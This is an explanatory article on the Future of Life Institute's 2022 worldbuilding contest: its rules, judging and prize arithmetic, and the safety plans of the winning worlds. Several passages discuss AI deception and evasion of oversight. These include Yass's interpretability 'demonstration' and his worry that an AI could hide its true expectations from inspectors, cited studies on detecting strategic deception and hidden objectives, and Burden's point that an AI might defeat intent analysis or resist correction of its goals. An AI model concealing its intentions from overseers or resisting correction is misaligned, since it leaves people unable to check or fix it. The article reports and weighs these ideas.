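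As an invented example, suppose a team's timeline says that in 2034 the US, the EU and China open their largest data centres to inspectors from a shared agency. The team also gives a data point for that year, that the agency employs 300 inspectors. Its answer about arms races then has to include the agreement and explain why three rivals would accept outside inspectors. If the team decides that an AI accident frightened all three, it also has to add the accident to the timeline, say in 2032.

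One of the stories then follows Amina, an inspector from Mombasa, on a visit to a data centre in southern China in 2045. One hall is using twice as much electricity as the operator declared, and she has until evening to decide whether to report it. Her visit raises questions that the answer skipped, such as whether the operator can turn her away and who protects her if she reports a company that a government favours. If the second story is about a teenager who trains one of the world's best AI systems in a bedroom, the team has a contradiction, because inspectors who visit only large data centres would never find that system. The team would then have to change one of the stories or the treaty.

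A reader can run checks like these without knowing how likely such a treaty is. This makes consistency much easier to judge than plausibility, and an entry can have one without the other. If a team assumes in all four parts that alignment was easy, the parts will agree even if that assumption is implausible.

Consistency also takes work when several people write at once. The members of Namgyal and Hanschke's team had full-time commitments, so they met once a week to collect ideas and drafts on a shared online whiteboard and did small tasks between meetings. Close to the deadline, they spent an intense weekend reading one another's answers and suggesting changes to make the entry more cohesive.

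### The compulsory media piece

The last part of an entry could be in any medium except text. Teams had to make it after the contest opened on 1 January 2022, and films and music could last no more than five minutes. Yelizarova said FLI did not want more writing because so much of the rest of the entry was already text.

The required media piece put some people off. In the comments on the Future of Life Institute's launch post, one reader liked having it as an option but said they would be surprised if requiring it proved worthwhile. Another had thought about entering but did not expect to produce anything decent in a reasonable time. A third was confident in their writing but said they had no talent for anything else and expected to find the attempt embarrassing. A fourth planned to keep trying prompts on wombo.art, a website that generates pictures from text, until it produced something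 acceptable.

In reply, one reader pointed out that the tasks called for quite different skills but that FLI seemed to be encouraging people to work together. Another thought the media piece was important if FLI wanted a wide audience, because most people are not drawn in by purely written fiction. As a compromise, someone proposed that FLI hire an illustrator for the worlds it published. The worlds would then share a common look, like the stories in an illustrated collection, and people who could only write could enter alone. One reader welcomed the idea, but FLI kept its rule.

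The complaint was reasonable for policy ideas, since the quality of a plan for governing AI doesn't depend on whether its author can draw. But FLI was also looking for artists, and for material it could show to people who would never read a questionnaire. The finalists' work included a podcast by Namgyal and Hanschke's team, a five-minute video by The Millennium Project, and a four-page comic that Wagner singled out. He also praised an entry in which a short story and a piece of music explore what it might be like to experience AI-made art of superhuman quality. The music added something that is hard to convey in prose, since a writer can only tell readers that a song is overwhelming.

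The requirement was also about to become easier to meet. In the same newsletter that announced the close of entries, Jones reported on DALL-E 2, a new OpenAI system that created images from written descriptions. Image generators have improved so much since then that a lone writer could now meet the requirement in an afternoon. Judges would therefore learn less from the result about what the team could do.

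### From 144 entries to a ranking

In February 2022, Yelizarova said that the judges would take a month to pick 20 finalists, the public would vote and comment on them for another month, and the judges would then use that feedback to rank them. But Jones wrote in early May that a review of all the applications came first and that the best would go to a panel of judges, "who will decide the winners", so it is unclear whether the panel or FLI's staff cut the 144 entries to 20.

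Some filter like this was probably unavoidable, because 144 full-length entries would contain more than 800,000 words of stories and answers, in addition to the timelines and videos.

The first cut decided the outcome for most teams, eliminating 124 and leaving twenty finalists. FLI had listed eighteen ranked prizes, so if it awarded all of them, at most two finalists would have gone without one. Public comments could affect how much a finalist won, but they came too late to help the eliminated teams.

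FLI's main published criteria were that a world be plausible, aspirational, consistent with the ground rules and internally consistent. In its launch post, FLI referred entrants to the contest website for definitions of "plausible" and "aspirational". It did not name the judges or give scores or the weight of each part in that post, on its project page or in the newsletters that reported the judging and the result. These documents therefore don't show whether a beautiful film could make up for a thin safety plan, or whether any judge knew enough about alignment to recognise an easy version of the problem. Kokotajlo had proposed warning entrants that judges would mark such versions down, but FLI's published instructions do not include that warning.

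Aguirre said the judges could award extra prizes for whatever they liked, and might give one to a film they loved "even if the rest of the build wasn't a winner". This suggests that the ranked prizes were meant for the world as a whole, and that one outstanding part would not be enough to win one.

During the public stage, all 20 finalists were online with a feedback form. According to Namgyal and Hanschke, FLI wanted to know whether people felt inspired by the worlds or would like to live in them. The public can answer that well, but judging whether an AI treaty is believable takes some knowledge of AI and of treaties.

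The replies would have been hard to compare, however. Twenty full-length entries contain about 115,000 words of stories and answers, plus 1,440 timeline items. Few people will have read them all, so different worlds had different readers. Finalists also recruited readers. The Millennium Project asked its followers to comment on its entry, and Wagner, who recommended several rivals, told forum members that his own was the best. A team with a large following could therefore collect more and friendlier comments than a lesser-known team with a better world. This bias would have done little harm if the judges read the feedback for arguments they had missed, but a lot if they treated the comments as votes.

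When Jones announced the winners, he was still inviting readers to give feedback on all the finalists, so FLI had uses for the comments besides ranking.

### The prize money

FLI listed one first prize, two second prizes, five third prizes and ten fourth prizes. The judges could add up to five more. Larger teams received larger prizes. For example, Aguirre said FLI would double the prize for a team of five.

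| Prize | Number | Solo entrant | Team of five | Each member of that team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Discretionary | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $4,000 | up to $800 |

At the solo rate, the ranked prizes add up to $60,000, and the top three account for two thirds of that. The discretionary prizes bring the total to $70,000. If every prize went to a team of five, FLI would pay twice as much, which explains the maximum of $140,000 that IEEE Spectrum reported. FLI advertised "$100,000+" in its launch post and "up to $100,000" on its project page, which is more than it could have paid if every winner had entered solo.

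The advertised figure was still a reasonable estimate. The contest's 352 entrants formed 144 teams, an average of 2.4 people each. Aguirre did not give the multiplier for teams of two, three or four, but if it rose in equal steps, a team of average size would have received about 36% more than a solo entrant. That would raise the full $70,000 to about $95,000. The actual total depended on the sizes of the winning teams, especially the top three.

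The multiplier also seems to have stopped at two, since otherwise very large teams could together have won more than $140,000. Wagner's favourites included a world by a team of seven. If the team's prize only doubled, each member would get two sevenths of what a solo winner received.

Each member of a team of five gets two fifths of the prize, double the one fifth they would get under an even split. Aguirre thought that an even split discourages people from forming teams. Doubling the share was a compromise, since paying every member the full amount would have removed the penalty for joining a team, but a single first prize would then have cost $100,000.

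Because FLI doubled the prize for teams, each member of a team of five would get two fifths of a solo entrant's prize if they split it evenly. For someone who wanted to win as much money as possible and did not mind the work, joining made sense only if the team was at least two and a half times as likely to win as they were alone. Without the doubling, it would have had to be five times as likely. Teams made more sense for people who were short of time. If the five also shared the work equally, each would do a fifth of it, so they would earn twice as much per hour even if the team's chances were no better than a solo entrant's. By FLI's schedule, Namgyal and Hanschke's team would have earned $800 each for its weekly meetings and the weekend it gave up, so it is unlikely that anyone joined for the money.

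FLI wanted teams partly because Aguirre expected them to have more fun and be more productive. It ran workshops, helped people find partners and set up a Discord group where they could meet. One forum reader announced plans to enter so that potential rivals could give up early if the competition looked too strong, or otherwise get in touch and join forces.

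## The first-place world and its plan for safe AI

Mako Yass won the contest as a solo entrant, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had raised its prizes for teams. Yass, who lives in Auckland, New Zealand, and calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer", had studied logic, computation and linguistics. In *Imagine*, an interview from FLI's later podcast about eight of the entries, he said he was drawn to the contest by complaints that its conditions were impossible to meet. He thought the critics had a good point, but he saw flaws in it.

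Yass shared the critics' main fear. He expects that researchers who keep training stronger systems will quite suddenly have one that makes its own plans and that nobody can switch off. He thinks science fiction is much too confident that AI will arrive gradually, with years of roughly human robots doing everyday jobs. Wagner had found the finalists as a group too relaxed about alignment, but Yass made its difficulty the central problem of his history. His world is therefore a good test of whether an entry could avoid what Kokotajlo called "easy mode".

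### One world with two names

The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), the page that introduces the interview, calls the winning world "To Light". Yass called it "Bridging Demonstration" when he updated a forum post about his entry to say that it had won. Both titles refer to the same world, since there was only one first prize and both accounts describe the same medicine, Brightmoss, and the same plan for inspecting AI.

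The finalists' numbers provide another link. Wagner had recommended World-281 for its symbiotic organism that improves people's health, and its author replied as "Entrant 281" to correct a rumour about Brightmoss. That author was also the finalist who pointed readers to an appendix. Neither Yass nor FLI explains why the world has two titles, but "Bridging Demonstration" presumably refers to the safety plan, in which a demonstration of danger moves the world from rivalry to cooperation.

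### Life in 2045

Brightmoss is a pill, designed by an AI, that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. Drones shaped like doves deliver it free in sachets. Yass later noticed that similar doves appear in *Terra Ignota*, a series of novels he admires, though at the time he could not imagine the drones looking like anything else. The pill also partly reverses mental ageing, which becomes one of its largest effects on society.

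People who want more can choose tempering, which moves a mind into a tougher medium where it can live indefinitely and think far better. Others would call this mind uploading, but Yass avoids the term because he doubts that anyone could send a whole brain down a wire or run it on anything like today's computers. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had no particular process in mind, since nobody could know it in advance. An author can attribute almost any invention to a superintelligence, and readers have little chance of checking whether the invention could exist by 2045.

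Everyone owns an equal share of all the resources humanity will ever be able to use, so wealth would be almost perfectly equal, with a Gini coefficient close to zero. Yass hoped that equal shares and excellent financial advice for everyone would keep things fair, but he left open whether governments would have to continue redistributing wealth.

By 2037 the average user of virtual reality spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it. Yass did not consider this as extreme as it sounds, because users wear something like ordinary glasses. He also thought that if virtual reality let researchers meet people from rival organisations as easily as their own colleagues, it might become hard to keep organisations separate enough for an arms race. That seems optimistic, because companies and armies keep secrets from people in the same building.

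Yass also spent more than an hour working out how someone would control a humanoid robot remotely. An operator who looked directly through the robot's eyes would feel sick, because the picture would lag behind every turn of the head. The software therefore builds a three-dimensional scene from the robot's cameras and lets the operator look around inside it. Yass expected plumbers, builders and fruit-pickers to use such robots, though he doubted they would matter much to history.

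Some tempered people have moved into space and built enormous structures around the sun, arranged so that everyone can talk to each other with as little delay as possible. The aligned AGI, once a separate ruler, has spread across the world and absorbed each person's wishes so thoroughly that Yass stopped treating it as a single agent and renamed it Peace. This comes close to Kokotajlo's suggestion of an AGI that holds the real power but follows human wishes. It is also hard to reconcile with FLI's rule about a balance between the US, the EU and China, since all three now live with the same all-powerful system.

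### The people who refuse

A few people reject all this and live in low-technology retreats without screens. They call Brightmoss "Apophys", after a flesh-eating fungus. The rumour began when civilians analysed the first, illegally distributed doses and noticed a superficial resemblance to the fungus. Others later debunked it, but the retreats had already adopted it, and many people die because they believe it. Yass had chosen the name Brightmoss partly to prevent such fears, because people have long used mosses as medicine and the name makes clear that the treatment is alive.

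One of Yass's two stories is set in a retreat, and the other follows someone six days into posthuman life. Together they show the new world from its edge and from inside. But this means half of the fiction is about retreats, and Yass told FLI that very few people live in them and that he had never made this clear.

Nobody forces the holdouts to take the treatment, and the others welcome anyone who changes their mind. Yass thought a good future had to leave room for refusal, but he also called each death a tragedy and made persuading these people the main work left to do. He estimated that an early death today loses 10 to 80 years of life, and that a death once tempering exists would lose hundreds of billions of years. With so much at stake, a society might find it very hard to stop at persuasion.

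Some readers disliked Yass's world as a whole. One critic commenting on his post found it absurd to reward a story about endless life when the planet cannot support people's present lifespans, and wanted new democratic and economic institutions instead. Yass replied that most people should keep working on such reforms, but that it would not have been honest to make them decisive in his history. Wagner, by contrast, had built his world around better institutions.

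### How the demonstration would work

Yass started from the belief that AI will be misaligned by default. He compares this to raising a child. A small child cannot yet follow the instruction "stay safe", so parents teach the cruder rule of never crossing the road without an adult. A person who still obeyed that rule at forty would have kept a goal suited to childhood. Yass thinks an AI could similarly acquire crude goals early in training and then protect them as it grows more capable.

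He did not expect abstract arguments about this to stop governments and companies from racing. He wanted evidence that a politician could not dismiss, and proposed to get it from the AI itself. He called the method a Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory, or "demoncatting" for short.

Well before AGI exists, researchers would begin by building tools to find out how an AI represents what it knows. Yass suggested looking for "landmark" facts that any capable system must have learned. For example, an AI's internal records might show that two unknown things share an unknown property and that the first is always above the second. Many interpretations would fit those facts alone, but thousands of further relations might leave only one, in which the things are the sky and the ocean and the property is blueness. Each identified symbol would then help researchers identify the symbols connected to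 it. Yass warned that matching one huge network of facts against part of another could take a great deal of computation, and that the records might not be readable at all. But researchers can copy and search a computer's memory in ways that they cannot with a brain.

Next, they would find the process by which the AI consults its own knowledge and use it to ask their own questions. Yass wanted to avoid the part of the system that talks to people, because a system that has learned to talk may also have learned to lie. He told FLI that this could be very difficult if developers kept building on large language models, as they since have, because those models learn to lie "before they know how to care what the truth is".

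The researchers would then ask what the AI expects to happen if they release it. Since they might not be able to translate a word like "human", Yass wrote some questions in purely physical terms. In one, a "probable human" is a place containing calcium carbonate in the shape of a skeleton, along with certain proportions of other chemicals. The researchers would ask how many there are in the solar system today, and how many the AI would expect in 1,000 years if it received unmonitored internet access tomorrow.

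Human bone is mostly calcium phosphate, so a very literal system might answer that there are no humans now. The question about today would at least expose this mistake, because people already know roughly what the answer should be. That makes it a useful check on any such translation.

If the AI predicted a sudden collapse in the human population, the researchers would take its prediction to world leaders. Yass thought leaders would have no excuse for racing once they learned that a machine in a nearby office had predicted that its own release would end humanity. They would agree to ban unjustifiably risky work and build safe AGI together. With enough preparation, software could carry out most of the earlier steps as soon as AGI appeared, which would shorten the dangerous period when AGI exists but nobody knows how to align it.

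In Yass's history, AI developers organise before governments become involved, through a Human Alignment Taskforce that coordinates the companies and laboratories that may be close to AGI. Every advanced AI research institution later has to join the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, a global alliance backed by all the major powers. The alliance also covers organisations that could build AGI but say they are not trying to. Shortly before the deadline, Yass realised that the alliance's thorough inspections would also expose other secret technology, which gives governments and companies a strong reason to refuse them.

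FLI asked him what would make researchers look for alarming answers in their own systems. He replied that none of them wants to die because of a misaligned AI, though he admitted that organisations do not always act accordingly. He suggested vast public funding for alignment teams inside every AI research organisation.

Researchers have since made some progress on interpreting models' internal activity. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple detector on a language model's internal activity. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary chat, but they considered it too weak for a robust defence. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams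 to find it. Three succeeded, using the model's internals, behaviour and training data. Finding a lie or a planted aim is still much easier than getting an honest thousand-year forecast from a system that may be cleverer than its examiners.

### Why an unreliable test might still help

Yass said his method could not certify an AI as safe. His main worry was that an AI that anticipated an inspection might hide its real expectations, and he did not know how to prevent this.

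The method can also raise a false alarm. If people freely decide to leave their biological bodies, the number of skeletons will fall sharply even though nothing has gone wrong. Tempering might do roughly this in "To Light", so the question about probable humans could produce a terrifying answer about the world Yass wanted people to hope for. He found it surprisingly difficult to write a physical question that distinguishes a massacre from a voluntary change, so he said "cataclysmic" instead of "catastrophic". A cataclysm could be good, and he feared that leaders who had learned to forbid every drastic change would keep humanity from its best futures.

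He thought the method could still be useful because it only has to work some of the time. The aim is to persuade leaders that dangerous AI is possible, and a single convincing case might persuade them. For example, if inspectors have an independent 20% chance of getting an honest, alarming answer from each dangerous system, they have about an 89% chance of getting at least one from ten such systems.

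But the chances may not be independent, since systems built in similar ways could all conceal their expectations for the same reason. Leaders also have to believe the answer, and a company that wants to release its product will look for an innocent explanation and can find several in the false alarms. Governments under pressure to move quickly may also treat a failure to find danger as permission to go ahead.

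These problems make it hard to say whether Yass avoided "easy mode". He did not assume alignment was easy, but his history requires inspectors to find readable knowledge and at least one honest answer, and then requires rival governments to react sensibly. Each of these depends partly on luck, though people can improve the odds by preparing.

### What Yass left for the appendix

Yass explained most of this reasoning in the appendix, which he published while the entry was still a finalist. He had left some of the worst risks out of the entry because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in material for the public, and he had also run out of time and space. He had worried about the possibility of concealment before he submitted, but he set it aside to finish, hoping that some AIs might not think of it.

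Yass also had doubts about the politics. In the entry, delegates to a convention need only a week of relaxed discussion to agree how a superintelligence should combine everyone's wishes. Yass called this a joke and wrote that he laughed every time he reread it. He had avoided predicting an endless quarrel in case the prediction helped to cause one. But he also thought he had been overconfident about simple ways of combining wishes. If a small group enjoyed cruelty, or if a weapon let a handful of people kill everyone, the rest might need a way to take power away from them. Somebody would then have to decide whose wishes should not get equal respect.

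The figure of 593 birds killed by misfiring drone interceptors was another joke. He expected no more than about ten such accidents, although he thought a system good enough to stop assassins' drones could kill far more birds. A reader of the entry could not have known which of its precise numbers were jokes rather than forecasts.

FLI allowed each team fewer than 250 words to explain how AGI had stayed safe, but Yass needed several thousand for his appendix. He meant the demonstration as a concrete proposal and worried that readers of the entry would take it as a symbol for whatever alignment researchers eventually do. The required media piece did not help to explain the proposal. He had wanted to make a radio play with a friend, but the writing took all his time, so he submitted a drawing instead. The judges still gave him first prize.

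Before the contest, Yass had seen no answer to the rivalry between countries, and his main hope had been that companies would do the right thing. Having to write a history that ended well led him to one possible answer, though he told the Future of Life Institute that he was not sure it was what the world needed.

The public heard more about the idea than about its limits. Yass's original entry accidentally implied that the method was a reliable test of alignment, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) let him correct it. But FLI told listeners in 2023 that he imagined tests that "could reveal the true intentions and expectations of AI systems", without mentioning that an AI might defeat them. According to the episode's transcript, the host also expanded the method's name with "catastrophic", the word Yass had asked people not to use. A policy team would have needed the appendix, which FLI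 had not asked for, to judge the proposal.

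## The second- and third-place worlds

Two worlds shared second place in the 2022 contest and five took third. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists "Crossing Points" as a second-place entry on its podcast episode page, but the host, Guillaume Riesen, introduces it as a third-place winner, and Namgyal and Hanschke, who helped write it, also report a third prize. Third place must be right, because FLI offered only two second prizes, which went to "Core Central" and "Peace Through Prophecy".

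Like Yass, the seven teams had to explain what kept AGI safe and who held power once it existed. Four put AGI under some form of central control. The other three let AIs live among people and relied on upbringing, shared bodies or mutual supervision to keep them friendly.

### "Core Central": one AGI for every government

The largest winning team had seven members from two neighbouring research centres in Cambridge: John Burden, Henry Shevlin, Lara Mani, Jessica Bland, Beba Cibralic, Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called their world "Meraki" when it announced the prize. FLI's podcast uses "Core Central", the name of the AGI that runs the world.

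Core Central occupies a supercomputer beneath Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It directs regional cores and others that specialise in fields such as health and education. The cores think so fast that messages between them seem slow to arrive, so each core has to make many decisions alone. Burden's inspiration was the octopus, which has a large part of its nervous system in its arms. Most people rarely notice the cores and deal instead with avatars, cheerful AIs that often have humanoid bodies and work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. The avatars constantly exchange information with the cores.

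The team's safety plan starts with building the AGI to copy the general wiring of the human mind. This allows "intent analysis", which means finding out what an AI plans to do before it acts. Burden illustrated the idea with a story from the video-maker Tom Scott, in which a company tells an AI to remove unlicensed music from the internet. The AI notices that people also remember unlicensed music, so it erases decades of songs from their memories. Protecting copyright sounds like a harmless goal, but anyone who saw the AI's plan would stop it.

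Burden told the Future of Life Institute that nobody yet knows how to do intent analysis, and that an AI might defeat it by deceiving itself about its intentions. Yass's demonstration has the same weakness, because both plans require people to get an honest answer by looking inside an AI that may be smarter than they are.

A UN agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, oversees the cores with about 10,000 people and many AIs. Its officers check that Core Central considers the values of many cultures and look for cores that have drifted from their purpose. Core Central would remove a rogue core. Burden stressed that the agency can only preserve existing alignment, because an AI with the wrong goals would resist attempts to change them. Riesen asked what would happen to a core that merely developed a wish to make beautiful music. Burden thought it might get a new job, but he worried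 that a core that can drift from education to gardening might also drift to murder.

The team wanted a single AGI because two AGIs, both trying to help humanity, could fight over small differences in their values. No government has to adopt Core Central, but people in countries that use it live visibly better than their neighbours, and by 2043 every government has joined. Burden was still unsure how he felt about this pressure to join. In 2045 the world is about to vote on becoming one country. Mani called unity a nice goal but did not know how realistic it was. A vote against it might change little, since the same system would go on advising every government.

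Life in this world includes longer lifespans, personal tutors and much less work. The main drawback is surveillance, because the cores need enormous amounts of data. Burden minded this less than he would mind human spies, since the cores are too alien to judge anyone, and he had assumed that people could opt out. But he also expected people who share their data to receive more benefits than those who keep it private. He accepted that centralisation could lead to totalitarianism, and had told CSER before the final result that the imagined world "isn't perfect". Some citizens campaign for independent local AIs, even though these would be less intelligent. Burden left that dispute for Core Central and the future world government to settle.

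### "Peace Through Prophecy": a treaty and a market for laws

Wagner, an aerospace engineer, made this world with Holly Oatley, who wrote the two stories, and the artist Diana Gurvich.

In the first of their history's three acts, companies and armies develop AI with hardly any coordination, and the economy grows fast. The second act is the "flash crash war", a near miss between the US and China. Each side's military AI wrongly classifies the other side's movements as preparations for an attack and responds, and the other AI treats that response as confirmation. People on both sides intervene just in time. Oatley was thinking of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false.

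The scare leads to the Delhi Accords, a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation but much broader. Governments research AI safety together, control the supply of advanced chips, keep the most advanced systems in closed laboratories and suppress powerful AI everywhere else. One of Oatley's stories hints at three such systems that may already be superhuman. The treaty also limits inequality. If the gap between rich and poor passes an agreed level, governments tax the top and pay the money to the bottom.

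Wagner draws on the philosopher John Rawls to explain why rivals would sign. Rawls argued that people would choose fair rules for a society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Wagner told the Future of Life Institute that as a student he would have welcomed an invention that made satellites easy to design, but as a working engineer he would petition his senator to stop it. In his story, AI is changing the world so fast that no country can tell whether it will win or lose, so they all accept limits. This explanation works less well for a country that already leads in AI or makes the best chips, because it has a fair idea of who would win. The near-war gives even the leader a reason to sign, because it has just seen how it could lose everything.

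The rest of the world uses new ways of making decisions. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price shows how likely traders think the event is. For example, a share might cost 40 cents and pay $1 if a candidate wins. A trader who thinks the candidate has a 60% chance of winning expects to make 20 cents per share, and pushes the price up by buying. Under liquid democracy, each citizen can vote directly or lend their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on.

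Wagner combined voting with markets. Citizens vote on what they want society to achieve, traders bet on which laws would achieve it, and the laws with the best odds take effect almost automatically. Riesen doubted that a crowd would be right about economic policy because, unlike an election result, the answer does not depend on what the traders themselves intend to do. Wagner replied that people with good models or strong convictions bet more, so a market gives them more influence than a vote would.

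A market also gives more influence to people with more money, and Wagner is interested in systems between equal votes and pure spending. One is quadratic funding, in which a public fund adds to people's donations and gives more to projects with many supporters. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give a library $1 each, it receives $10,000, but if one person gives it $100, it receives only $100.

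Many citizens live in "affinity cities", which people choose for a shared interest or way of life. Wagner pointed to Próspera, a real settlement in Honduras that is allowed to write some of its own laws. Riesen wondered about a child who grows up in a town devoted to surfing but hates the water, and Oatley agreed that family ties could make it hard to leave.

Wagner called the global suppression of AI and the control of chips in this world "almost totalitarian". He also said that people had not really tried his favourite institutions and would have to work out many problems with them. He hoped researchers would solve alignment early enough to make the Delhi Accords unnecessary. The treaty was his plan B, for readers who think everything is lost once governments become involved. It gives researchers more time, but they still have to solve alignment before it breaks down.

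### "Hall of Mirrors": an AGI in quarantine

Michael Vassar's team confined its AGI even more strictly. Vassar is a former president of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics at University College London, advised him on what readers would accept, and Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and music.

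The world's only AGI is Siren, which belongs to DeepMind. It composes music and has written books on a few approved subjects. DeepMind screens everyone who comes near it and keeps monitoring even people who have only heard its music. Vassar said that allowing Siren more than a tiny influence would end the world almost immediately. He thinks people would need thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress before they could safely release an AGI, and that they cannot make that much progress in twenty years.

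Less general AI does everything else. It could replace nearly all office workers, but they keep their jobs for political and personal reasons. They spend their days on office politics and see AI therapists to recover. In the US, only Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart can still organise anything on a large scale, while elected officials get things done mainly by influencing their supporters. Cryptocurrency hides wealth so well that kidnapping gangs keep the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy those records to find investors.

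Most people are comfortable, with cheap travel, almost free energy and good medicine. Children learn four or five times faster than today, and employers may not consider where anyone went to school. But AI has sorted people into media bubbles that no longer agree on what is real. In the largest, which is Chinese, machines coach people to show gratitude to their parents, and life expectancy is well over 100. Vassar thought the second largest might consist of hundreds of millions of people trapped in pornographic worlds. The Future of Life Institute asked listeners whether they could get excited about a world with such trade-offs.

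Vassar told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that his society had a more than 70%, and perhaps more than 80%, chance of falling apart before it reached the state he described. He also found it "extremely contrived" that people would survive an AGI that arrived as early as his did. His best guess was that they would survive because AGI would take much longer to arrive, which FLI's rules did not allow.

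### "Crossing Points": expensive AGI and stubborn human nature

In the Bristol and Edinburgh team's world, AGIs need so much computing power that they work mainly for governments and large companies, under the supervision of a UN consortium. Vanessa Hanschke told the Future of Life Institute that AI runs in data centres that consume a lot of energy, though people imagine it in a cloud. She mentioned a reported cost of $100 million for training ChatGPT. Large, expensive machines are easier to find and regulate than small ones. This protection would weaken if AGI became cheap, because the consortium would have many more owners to supervise.

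The US and the EU have AGI "oracles" that predict the results of policies. Another AGI decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes so that countries have less reason to fight. Countries then have a reason to fight over control of this system, so the AGI creates a virtual war space where they compete for the right to influence its updates. Elaine Czech, another member of the team, compared it to sports betting and the Olympics. The virtual war gives aggression an outlet, but a country that loses could still start a real one, and influence over a very powerful machine depends on skill at a game.

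The team was more interested in how ordinary people live with simpler tools. One story features an Indonesian grandfather whose excellent AI health adviser does not understand his dialect. A popular tutor called Skill Jump began as employee training software, and activists took it over when the company failed. In the other story, a household robot cooks, cleans and harvests plants in the attic. As machines take over such work, a "manual labour revolution" leads to a wider basic income, a regular payment to everybody.

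Czech credited a teammate, Susan Lechelt, with the history behind this part. Household appliances cut domestic work from almost 60 hours a week in the early 1900s to 18 by 1975, which helped more women take paid jobs. But somebody still has to charge, update and repair the machines, and Czech said this unnoticed work tends to fall on women and carers.

Other problems remain in 2045. Governments monitor passports and purchases so closely that living privately is hard, and migrants without digital records face discrimination because nobody knows anything about them. A group of "heavily unplugged men" sometimes carries out terrorist attacks against technology. The team saw extremists as a sign that society is failing somebody, and accepted that such groups will appear in any society that allows free will.

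Hanschke could not imagine AI removing most barriers for disabled people and minorities, because AI learns from records of the world as it is. Software developers sometimes ask her whether they are "ethical now", and she thinks the work of being ethical is never finished. Namgyal and Hanschke added a disclaimer that people could still use the solutions in their imagined world for bad purposes.

### "Digital Nations": raising AI like children

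Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley created the world that IEEE Spectrum featured for its brain-like AGI. All three were living in Kenya at the time. Whitaker advises start-ups, Kamande runs a company that teaches children science, and Findley works in humanitarian aid.

Their AGIs, known as digital persons, run on a new kind of hardware and grow up in digital nurseries. Early attempts to raise them under tight control produce stunted and even suicidal minds. The ones that turn out well are free to argue, make mistakes and form relationships. Whitaker believes that people correct their errors through open disagreement and that children rebel against too much control, so he expected the same of AIs.

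Riesen asked what the team would do if a strict, oppressive upbringing produced better AIs. Whitaker said he would accept a better explanation but found that one hard to believe. The safety of this world depends on whether he is right. If the kindest way to raise an AI is also the safest, people never have to choose between kindness and safety, which makes alignment much easier than it might be. This looks like the "easy mode" that Kokotajlo warned about, although the team seems to have chosen it because they believe it, not to make the plot work.

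Tonga is the first digital nation. Rising seas force most Tongans abroad, and the UN continues to recognise their state even though it has lost its land. Other communities then demand similar status. By 2045 there are perhaps 200 digital nations, some with their own passports and currencies, and people can join several and leave when they like. The team had not heard of any real plan of this kind. Within a year of the contest, however, the nearby island state of Tuvalu announced that it would become the first digital nation and began making a digital copy of its land.

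Some digital persons start their own nations. In the team's video, Kamande plays one of these founders, Mama Akili, who invites people to join her nation. Whitaker told the Future of Life Institute that Mama Akili relies on persuasion and leaves the choice to them. Persuasion is better than force, but people may find it hard to refuse an extremely intelligent recruiter.

Technology makes it easier to stay close to people far away, and trade and travel become freer across parts of Africa. The team expected the elimination of malaria and, by about 2038, the end of extreme poverty in the Congo. But population growth absorbs much of the new wealth, and inequality hardly falls until digital persons help people find better moral answers. Whitaker gave the example of a dilemma with two existing solutions, where people find a third that pleases them more than either. He admitted he did not know what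 such answers would be.

### "AI for the People": lawmakers by lot and minds in bodies

The sixth podcast episode covers the world created by the writer Chi Rainer Bornfree, the activist Micah White, who helped start Occupy Wall Street, and the illustrator J.R. Harris. Many people in this world have AI implants in their brains that connect to large servers in orbit. The team put the servers there so that no country would own them, following the model of the International Space Station.

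Bornfree told the Future of Life Institute that the best way to align AI with humanity is to put it inside a living body. An AI on a server could survive a much hotter planet than people can, but one that depends on a body has a reason to keep both the body and the planet healthy. Riesen asked why the AI would not think of itself as living in orbit and treat people as spare parts. Bornfree replied that it would enjoy the information it gets from human senses. Even if it does, it could keep a person alive for their eyes and ears, as a farmer keeps cattle, without caring what the person wants.

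The US and the UK spread political power unusually widely by choosing lawmakers by lot, as courts choose jurors, so more citizens spend time governing. The oldest objection comes from Plato, who thought a city should leave government to experts just as it leaves ships to shipbuilders. Bornfree answered that political questions rarely have one best solution, so a varied group has an advantage, and that people learn politics by doing it. The lawmakers would also hear from experts before deciding, with help from AI that would have to be more accurate than the systems of 2023.

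People receive an income by selling their personal data through Our Time, a social network that anonymous hackers designed to encourage empathy. When Riesen asked how its owners would make money, Bornfree was not sure. The economy also uses Klima, a digital currency backed by carbon kept out of the atmosphere. Klima is a real currency, and Bornfree and White had invested in it.

The team's most unusual invention lets people understand animals. Bornfree got the idea from a news story about researchers using AI to interpret the sounds of pigs. In 2045, someone with an implant can hear a dog bark and get a rough translation. People treat nature differently after discovering that humans are not the only minds that matter. Another feature lets people sense what somebody else is feeling. Bornfree acknowledged that this raised "all kinds of privacy problems", and imagined that people would have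 to consent first. The larger drawback is that humans may have to give up the belief that they are special, along with some cherished ideas about free will.

### "Computing Counsel": AIs that supervise one another

Mark L., a machine-learning expert who trained as a chemical engineer, made this world with Patrick B., a mechanical engineer, and Natalia C., a biological anthropologist. Its inhabitants try several safety methods in turn, starting with a bad one.

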